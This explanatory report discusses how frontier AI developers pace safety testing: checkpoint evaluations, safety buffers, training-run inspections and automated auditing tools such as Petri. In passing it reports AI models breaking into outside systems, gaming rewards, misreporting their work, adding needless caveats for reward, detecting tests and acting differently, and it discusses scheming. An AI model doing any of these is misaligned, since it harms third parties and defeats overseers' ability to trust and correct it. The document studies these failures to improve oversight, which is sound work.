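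Apollo concluded that learning much more would require substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage. The summary in the system card, which Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, says that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without the assessment. By 6 February, 13 days after Apollo received its first checkpoint, Anthropic was correcting the published system card. The missing experiments therefore caused no reported delay, but they left a gap in the evidence. If a developer keeps to its release date, the effects of poor preparation will not show in its schedule.

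The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did reach findings on the same model after three working days of testing. It checked whether the model would sabotage safety research and found no case of it. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of these interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for each of two earlier Claude models. But when the Institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80 per cent of the time, more often than either earlier model. The Institute warned that this awareness complicated its results, and much the same problem had led Apollo to give no findings.

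Apollo could probably have begun some of its experiments earlier, since older Claude models also detected when they were being tested. Apollo could have used them to develop more realistic scenarios, though these might not have worked on Opus 4.6, which was better at detecting tests. Anthropic's researchers instead suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated some of the audits. An outside group could also prepare for this in advance, but the developer would have to give it access to the model's internals.

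*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, argues that Anthropic treated Apollo's result as a procedural footnote rather than a warning. That is a little unfair, because the card gives the episode its own section and calls the result inconclusive. But the critique is right that the problem goes beyond Apollo, since the Institute ran into it too.

The episode is also a reason to tell outside testers about a model before it is ready. METR's template has developers share their test scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. Before a larger training run, an outside reviewer must also approve a written case that the next model won't cross a threshold without the necessary protections. An organisation like Apollo could use such forecasts to hire staff and test experiments on existing models. If the developer told it during training that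 checkpoints' outputs mentioned tests unusually often, it could change its plans before its access began.

A developer that gives testers early notice reveals its commercial plans, and if its forecast is wrong, the testers may prepare for the wrong model. A confidentiality agreement and payment for the preparation would mostly solve these problems. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since gone further by bringing evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture into the company with "employee-like access". Such access should let evaluators learn about a model's problems during training, but they will still need enough time with the final version.

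### When the tests are ready but the safeguards are not

A test may show on time that a model is dangerous, but the release will still be delayed if the safeguards don't exist yet. Under METR's template, a developer must halt further frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluations that security matches the model's abilities. Most large security projects take longer than four weeks, so the work has to start before the evaluations do.

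The Frontier Model Forum describes how some developers avoid waiting for test results. They install safeguards strong enough for any result they think likely, then release the model to a limited group while detailed testing continues. The drawback is that the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary.

Suppose a filter costs $10 million and takes eight weeks to build, and the developer sees a 30 per cent chance that the model will need it. If the developer waits for the test results, it loses 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 weeks on average. If it builds the filter early, it wastes $10 million in the other 70 per cent of cases, or $7 million on average. Building early is worthwhile if a week of delay costs more than

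$7 million ÷ 2.4 = about $2.9 million.

If a later model will need the filter anyway, little of the money is wasted and the break-even point is much lower.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards had fallen behind. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches and would last until Anthropic could improve the classifiers.

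IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that the models had not met the company's standards, but in the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei says it was the classifiers that had not met them. If he is right, Anthropic can end the wait by improving the classifiers, without retraining the models. The word "general" also allows for limited releases. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released models to selected partners first.

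In that passage, Amodei's condition for ending the pause includes no date or measurable standard. Anthropic was more specific earlier in the year, when it paused some training and reassigned the teams. Axios reported that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. A release standard could be just as specific. It might set the share of harmful requests that the classifiers must catch, the share of harmless ones they may block by mistake, and the number of hours they must withstand expert attack. Engineers could then measure their progress months before the model was finished.

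Late safeguards may also become a bigger problem for developers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the law to allow "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a law, a developer could not choose to release on time with weak filters.

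Anthropic might have avoided the wait by spending more on safeguards sooner. It had warning in February, when Opus 4.6 became too capable for its cyber tests and the company said it was prioritising harder tests and better monitoring for cyber misuse. Nine months later, its classifiers were still not good enough. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had by then moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from the teams that train models and run them for customers. If these people had moved in the spring, the classifiers would probably have been better by November. The transfers also suggest that Anthropic's managers saw a shortage of staff as part of the problem.

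Anthropic had to pause even though dozens of people had already moved. Nolan's figures cover four kinds of work, so they don't show how many people joined the classifier team or when. Some of the work may also have depended on the new models, because engineers can't know how strict a filter must be until they know what a model can do for someone who gets past it. Moving engineers earlier would have taken them away from training, which might have made the models late too.

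## Testing the model while it is still training

Engineers can start testing what a model can do before the final candidate is ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, while a model called Astra was still in training, early evidence suggested that it might reach the Critical level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After the early finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The early evidence gave the safeguards teams up to 25 days more notice than the confirmed result would have.

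A model keeps changing until training ends, though, so a developer that acts on early results needs to know how wrong they might be.

### From checkpoint to confirmation test

The team first chooses which checkpoints to test. The end of pretraining is a natural point because weeks or months of later training may remain. The team can test again after each major stage of that training, and once more at the latest point that leaves time for the slowest test. In the earlier 25-day schedule, that point came 20 days before the final candidate.

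A checkpoint from the middle of a stage can look weaker than it is. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights as pretraining ends, and this alone improves the model. A pretrained checkpoint also follows instructions poorly, so it may fail a test it has the knowledge to pass. To get a fairer result, the team can copy the checkpoint, give the copy a shortened version of the remaining training, and test the copy. This takes extra computing but doesn't delay the main run.

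The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the checkpoint's full ability. METR compared twelve company policies and found that seven commit to this. The team should use the same tools and prompts on the checkpoint as it plans to use on the final candidate. Otherwise it can't tell how much of any later improvement came from training rather than better tools.

The team then compares the checkpoint with earlier models at the same stage. Suppose a developer's last three models gained 6, 9 and 15 percentage points on a test of a dangerous skill between this stage and release. The new checkpoint scores 48 per cent, and the capability threshold is 60. The average gain of 10 points would leave the model just below the threshold, at 58, but a gain of 15 would take it to 63. The developer should therefore finish the safeguards as if the model will cross the threshold. If the checkpoint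 had scored 30, even the largest gain would leave the model at 45, and the safeguards team could work on something else.

Researchers have also tried to forecast abilities without testing a checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers, and then uses that rating to predict scores on tests of software work, hacking and AI research. It makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because better tools and prompts raise the scores. Such forecasts can help a developer decide when to start preparing, but they describe the general trend, so a developer with an unusual training recipe would learn more from testing its own checkpoints.

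When the final candidate is ready, the team runs the confirmation test. The number of tasks it needs depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the margin of error is about

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the final candidate solves 52 per cent of the tasks. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is ten points, so the model's true success rate could be 62 per cent and the team can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold. With 400 tasks, the margin is five points and the model is probably below the threshold. A developer with enough computing power can run the tasks at the same time, so 400 need not take longer than 100. Using fewer tasks therefore makes the result less precise and saves little time, unless people have to score them.

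The confirmation test should also cover refusals and other behaviour, since these can change even if the model's ability doesn't.

### Safety buffers

If an earlier model scores low enough, the developer may not need to test the final candidate at all. It sets an alarm well below the dangerous level and assumes that its models can't close the gap before the next round of tests. This gap is the *safety buffer*:

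alarm level = dangerous level − expected progress before the next test − allowance for better tools and error.

In the forecasting example in the last section, scores rose by ten points with each fourfold increase in computing, and the threshold was 60 per cent. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase needs a ten-point margin for progress between tests. If it adds five points for better tools and error, it has to set the alarm at 45 per cent. While scores stay below that, it can release new models without waiting for a test.

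The drawback is that the developer must act early. On the same trend, a model reaches the alarm level of 45 per cent with 32 units of computing and the dangerous level of 60 per cent with 256. If the developer quadruples its computing every year, the alarm goes off 18 months before the trend reaches the dangerous level. The developer must then install safeguards it doesn't yet need or start testing its final candidates.

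Testing the final candidate removes most of the guesswork about progress, but it puts the test on the critical path.

| | Test an earlier model and rely on a buffer | Test the final candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait after training** | None, unless the alarm has gone off | As long as the tests take |
| **Main cost** | Safeguards that arrive long before they are necessary | Lost time, and testers on standby |
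| **Main way to fail** | The model improves more than the buffer allows | The release date leaves too little time to test properly |

Developers can combine the two approaches by running the long tests on a checkpoint and a short confirmation test on the final candidate. The short test replaces most of the buffer.

A buffer works only while models are well below the threshold. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had become too capable for many of Anthropic's tests, and Astra has since crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber ability. The developer of such a model mainly needs to know whether the safeguards work, and has to test them on the version people will use. Buffers are now more useful for dangers that are still remote and for developers some way behind the leaders.

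### How often to test

A buffer has to cover all the progress a model makes between two tests, so the first safety policies limited that progress. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first. OpenAI chose to test after every twofold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind set a target of testing after every sixfold increase, or every three months of progress in later training. On the invented scale above, these intervals would need allowances of about 5 points for OpenAI, 10 for Anthropic and 13 for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's rule allowed the narrowest buffer but required twice as many tests as Anthropic's for the same growth. Even Anthropic's looser schedule was hard to keep, and the company admitted finishing some evaluations three days late.

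The companies have since changed their rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, is built around Risk Reports and provides for outside review. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February, it planned to publish one every three to six months. Several models can come out between reports, so the tests for each release have to cover the time in between.

OpenAI now ties much of its safety work to what a model can do and how people are using it. Since August it has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also monitors all *reinforcement learning* that involves tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. (Reinforcement learning is the part of later training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out protections for each stage. They start with sealed-off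 test environments during research. Internal deployment adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release adds protection against misuse.

Google DeepMind's policy, which was at version 3.0 in METR's December 2025 comparison, sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold meant to leave a safety buffer before a model reaches one of these levels. It can test more often if progress speeds up.

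The amount of computation used in training would be a poor trigger for any of these tests. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. As Anthropic's chief science officer, he can compare the company's real figures with public estimates, which he says have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A comment quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes later training.

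Suppose a developer keeps its training runs the same size while better methods make each unit of computing five times as effective every year. A rule that requires a test after every fourfold increase in raw computing would never require another one, while the same rule applied to effective computing would require one about every ten months. However, the developer can't measure effective computing directly. It has to estimate how much computing its old methods would have needed to match the new model, and the estimate depends on which result it tries to match.

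### Pretraining loss as a trigger

One candidate is *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, then over *N* tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ.

A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41 per cent. A developer can measure loss at every checkpoint with little compute, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

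In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use loss to set shared safety standards. He expects important new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. A safety team could therefore use loss to decide when to test more thoroughly, but not to decide which abilities to test for.

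The trend in loss can also change suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A team that extended the old trend by six months would have expected a fall of 0.011, but the new trend gives 0.078. Loss now improves about as much in three months as it used to in 21, so developers that test at fixed time intervals would need much wider buffers or much shorter intervals.

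Comparing loss between companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's loss per token look lower. This matters for an industry-wide limit but not for a developer that compares its own checkpoints on the same text with the same tokenizer.

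A more serious problem for checkpoint testing is that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
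| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either but scored only ten points higher than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A safety team that relied on loss to decide when to test would have seen almost no reason to test o1 again.

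According to oaoage, Anthropic also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous, and that developers could alter the loss figure by changing how they train or measure. Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A single developer planning its tests could reasonably compromise by using loss during pretraining and switching to direct tests of ability once reinforcement learning begins.

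### How well a checkpoint predicts the final model

The o1 figures suggest that tests on a checkpoint from the end of pretraining can badly underestimate the final model. A checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning should be closer to the final model, but it leaves less time for tests and repairs. Which checkpoint to test depends on how the developer will use the result. An early one is good enough for deciding whether to start building a filter, but a decision to release the model needs evidence from a late one.

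When OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the safety results published with it came from an earlier, weaker checkpoint. If he was right, the published scores were closer to a minimum for the released model's scores than to an estimate of them. OpenAI's conclusions could still have been correct if the buffer below each threshold was larger than the model's improvement after that checkpoint, but readers couldn't check this without results from both versions. A developer that reports a checkpoint's scores should therefore also publish the results of the confirmation test on the final model.

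Sometimes the checkpoint is an older product. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on backslashN's post, infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves that both companies probably continue pretraining models they have already released. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If developers do this, they already have months of test results and real use from an earlier version of each new model, and can focus their tests on what the extra training changed.

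Tools can change a model's test results without further training, as Anthropic's experimental scaffold did for Opus 4.6. A developer may build similar tools after its safety tests have finished. It can guard against this by testing with better tools than it expects to release, or by testing again whenever the tools improve.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

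Testing the final candidate would not have prevented this, because the tests were unsuitable. Better tests will also take longer. If a model misbehaves only after three days of work, a test has to run for about three days. Buying more chips lets the developer run hundreds of copies at once and catch rarer failures, but it doesn't produce the first result any sooner. Long tests are therefore among the most valuable to start on a checkpoint. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so developers can't count on finding a quick substitute for long tests.

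### Training pauses in 2026

Problems found during training can delay the training. During an internal test in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It allowed code execution again fairly quickly, with restrictions, and decided case by case which other work could resume.

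OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This is like checkpoint testing but happens earlier, with a small run standing in for a large one that hasn't started. It has the same weakness, since the large run may produce behaviour that the small ones did not.

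OpenAI acknowledges that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two-week pause probably delayed the affected models by up to two weeks, depending on how much other work could continue. OpenAI might have avoided much of this delay by building the isolated environments and monitoring earlier, because neither depended on the finished models.

The new monitoring also requires computing and staff time for as long as it runs. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips,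 that work would take about a fifth longer. Buying a fifth more chips would mostly remove that delay.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' responses and quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Planned checkpoint tests would partly meet that demand. A developer that decides in advance which results will stop a run can schedule the tests and plan other work for its staff and chips during a pause.

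Even with its new requirement for evidence throughout training, OpenAI unexpectedly had to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra at the release decision in September. This is weak evidence against the requirement, because much of the model's training may have come before it, but OpenAI still needed the final check.

### Inspecting the training run

Both companies traced the summer's incidents partly to their reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, described the behaviour of OpenAI's models as score-seeking rather than part of a long-term scheme. Testing checkpoints can show that a model has started to cheat for a higher score, but finding out why requires looking at the training.

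Supporters of *training-run assessments* want outside experts to test models during training as a regular part of safety work. These experts would examine checkpoints along with the tasks, examples and reward signals that produced them. They would also review how the developer responded to warning signs.

| Evidence | What it could reveal that a final test might miss |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Bad behaviour that appears during training and later disappears from view |
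| Training tasks and examples | A faulty task that teaches the model to cheat |
| Reward signals | A score that encourages the model to hide its reasoning |
| Record of the developer's decisions | Repeated fixes that removed a symptom but left its cause |

The main argument for testing a model during training is that this could reveal *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A skilled schemer would behave well whenever it might get caught, so a final test might find nothing. But a model would probably have to learn this skill. Early in training, it might misjudge when people were watching or reason openly about how to please the program that grades it. Assessors who tested checkpoints could catch these clumsy attempts and check whether training had rewarded them. If it had, the final model might have become better at scheming rather than stopped.

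Records of the developer's decisions matter because repeated attempts make a good final result less convincing. Suppose a test catches a certain flaw 90 per cent of the time. A single flawed model has a 10 per cent chance of passing. If the developer trains ten versions, all with the flaw, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The version that passes looks the same as one that never had the flaw. An assessor who knew about the nine failures would want a different test.

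OpenAI has already made a mistake that such an inspection could catch. *AI News*, an online digest, reports that the company disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded some models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, during reinforcement learning. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and grading it could teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning while still behaving badly. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had already released. The company found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. A final test that relied on the same reasoning would be a poor way to check for such damage, but inspecting the reward signals could have exposed the error before release.

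These assessments can run alongside training, so they need not add time after the final candidate is ready. A serious finding could still cause a delay if the developer has to retrain from an earlier checkpoint, but the developer would lose less work than if it had found the fault at the end of training.

Secrecy is a larger obstacle than time. Training data are mainly valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect them by letting assessors study them on its own computers and limiting what they take away. This doesn't protect a new algorithm, which may be simple enough for an assessor to remember after reading one sentence. To reveal less, a developer could start by sharing an old training run, or share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differed sharply. It could also run the assessors' tests itself and return the results, but then the assessors couldn't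 follow up on a surprising result.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI is starting to give outsiders the kind of access that deeper assessments would need. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to work inside the company.

Nobody yet knows whether scheming is easier to detect during training than at the end. Assessors have no confirmed skilled schemer among released models to test their methods on. The case for inspecting reward signals and training tasks is stronger, because developers have already found faults in both. Developers could therefore begin with those inspections and with checkpoint tests, which need less access, while researchers work out how to recognise scheming.

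## Automating safety assessments

Developers have AI models do much of the testing because testing several checkpoints as well as the final candidate multiplies the work, and a confirmation test has to be quick. Anthropic began using such tools because models can behave in far more ways than researchers could check by hand.

Automation can cut the time it takes to run and grade tests from weeks to hours. It saves much less time when people have to check the results, and it can also cause delays. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to stop some automated tests because models had broken into real companies' systems during the tests.

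### From scenario to report

An assessment starts with a scenario, such as a two-sentence description of a model that handles a company's accounts and discovers that its manager is hiding losses. Another AI model, the *auditor*, turns the scenario into a conversation with the model being tested. According to *Petri*, an overview of Anthropic's tool of the same name, the auditor can send messages, rewrite the tested model's standing instructions, invent tools for it to use, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something different.

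The tested model then works through the scenario, usually over many turns. Because the tools are simulated, it can appear to move money or delete files without affecting any real accounts or computers.

Next, a *judge*, also an AI model, reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception or willingness to help with misuse. People review doubtful cases, though other models can sort them first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines internal monitoring in which cases pass from the first detectors to a reviewing model and an investigating agent before reaching the staff who respond.

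OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A model can draft much of this documentation overnight from the test results, but managers still have to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Much of the preparation can happen before the new model exists. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises researchers to try draft scenarios on a few existing models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily when given the opportunity. If even those models behave well, the scenario may not offer much temptation.

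### Petri, Bloom and Inspect

Inspect is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute for running evaluations. The Decoder reports that Anthropic built its tool Petri on Inspect and first tried Petri on 14 leading models, finding problems that included deception.

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, has 181 scenarios. Anthropic ran each model through all of them with two auditors, which produced 362 transcripts per model. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then scored every transcript. A judge might be lenient towards models from its own company, and comparing the three sets of scores could reveal this.

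Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour at once, while Bloom, which Anthropic introduced in *Bloom* (2025), measures how often one kind occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios that might provoke it. To check how well models grade the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers scored 40 by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that it put the transcripts in exactly the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.75, so the choice of judge matters. Even the best judge could miss a rare, serious failure, and 40 transcripts are too few to show how often that happens.

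Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the tested model so that researchers can adjust each independently. After the transfer, Anthropic no longer controls both its models and the main tool for auditing them.

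OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a combination of automated assessments that includes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests suit confirmation testing because a team can repeat them exactly on each version of a model. Audits are better at finding problems that nobody thought to list.

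### How many trials a developer needs

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a developer sees none, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes an hour and 1,000 run at once, the test takes about 30 hours.

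| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time with 1,000 one-hour trials at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | about 62 days |

The lower rates matter because popular models do so many tasks. A model that performs a million tasks a day and fails once in 10,000 will fail 100 times a day. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (1 in 10,000) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent (1 in 500,000). These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because a completion may be much shorter than an hour-long task. But a test with 3,000 trials has a 74 per cent chance of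 missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to establish the same limit on the failure rate. If the developer changes the model to fix the failure, the earlier trials no longer count and it has to run another 30,000.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent and represent real use. A developer could reach 30,000 trials by running each of Petri's 181 scenarios about 166 times, but it would learn little about situations outside those scenarios. If the model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats would add no information, so the developer would have only 181 trials and the bound would be 1.7 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. It would do better to use the same computing on more varied scenarios.

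### Long tasks, people and repairs

More chips don't shorten a single task. If a task takes a model 14 days, the first result arrives after 14 days however many copies run at once. A developer with room for 1,000 copies can rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent in that time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30 batches run one after the other, or 420 days.

A developer could save some of this time by starting copies of the new model partway through records of earlier long tasks, for instance at day ten. This would work only if the new model would have reached a similar position on its own. Otherwise, the test might miss the small early mistakes that lead to a large one later.

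Other parts of an assessment, such as expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, depend on people. The Frontier Model Forum considers these slower than automated tests but better evidence of real danger.

| Work | What automation shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Thousands can run at once | Setting up and securing the test environment |
| Long tasks | More copies give more precise results | Each copy runs for the full length of the task |
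| Grading | Judges read transcripts in parallel | People check the doubtful ones |
| Trials with human participants | Software scores the answers | Participants have to do the work |
| Report | A model writes the first draft | Experts judge whether the tests measured the right thing |
| Repairs | Tools help to find the cause | Engineers change the model or safeguards and test again |

Experts can finish reviewing safety tests before the next model is ready, because they don't need that model to do the review. Transluce, an independent research organisation, is reviewing whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The work is scheduled to last six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

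Repairing faults is harder to automate than detecting them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company fell behind in checking its reinforcement learning environments. Automated tools flagged faulty environments, but a person had to decide each case, and by spring 2026 new faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Faster detection alone would have lengthened the queue. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to the environments it used in training for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and put those back only after fixing them.

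Automation can find faults early, when they take less work to fix. In February, Anthropic noticed during training that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, losing three days of training.

Testing took only two days of the earlier 22-day schedule, so the developer would gain more from automating fault diagnosis than from buying more testing capacity.

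### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real failures or raise false alarms. If it catches 80 per cent of failures and misses the rest at random, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n). The developer then needs 37,500 trials instead of 30,000 for the same bound, which adds only seven and a half hours. But if the judge always misses one kind of failure, extra trials will not reveal it.

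False alarms are more likely to hold up a release. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of 30,000 transcripts, people have 300 to check. At 20 minutes each, this takes 100 hours, or two and a half working days for a team of five. At 5 per cent, it takes the same team twelve and a half working days, far longer than the 30-hour test.

A long run of false alarms may also make reviewers careless. If the model fails once in 10,000 trials, the team will find about three real failures among some 300 false alarms. Anthropic had a similar problem when reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about its training environments as false positives, leaving flawed environments in use for longer.

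Reviewers can also dismiss valid warnings when a model seems trustworthy. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a researcher's testing of Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model seemed so honest that the researcher first took the judges' warnings for software bugs. The researcher then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what its solutions did.

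A team can estimate how many failures an automated judge misses by mixing known failures into the transcripts it reviews. If the judge catches 45 out of 50, the team can estimate that it misses roughly 10% of similar failures. The team can test its human reviewers the same way. OpenAI checks its internal monitors against recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Teams can run these checks before the final candidate model is ready, although a new model may fail in ways the examples don't cover.

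Speed can also leave gaps in coverage. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where a model had reached the internet by mistake. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

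Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to do Claude's review. A search this thorough was possible only with automation, but the earlier, faster attempt had given an incomplete answer.

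### When a model recognises the test

An automated test can run 30,000 times and still mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's December 2026 statement as saying that the company's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from tools can reveal the test to the model.

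The problem extends beyond American companies. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent for test awareness.

Recognizing a test can also affect a model's ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A developer that looked only at the final score would have overestimated the model's skill at searching.

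Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in some OpenAI tests and in comparable real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

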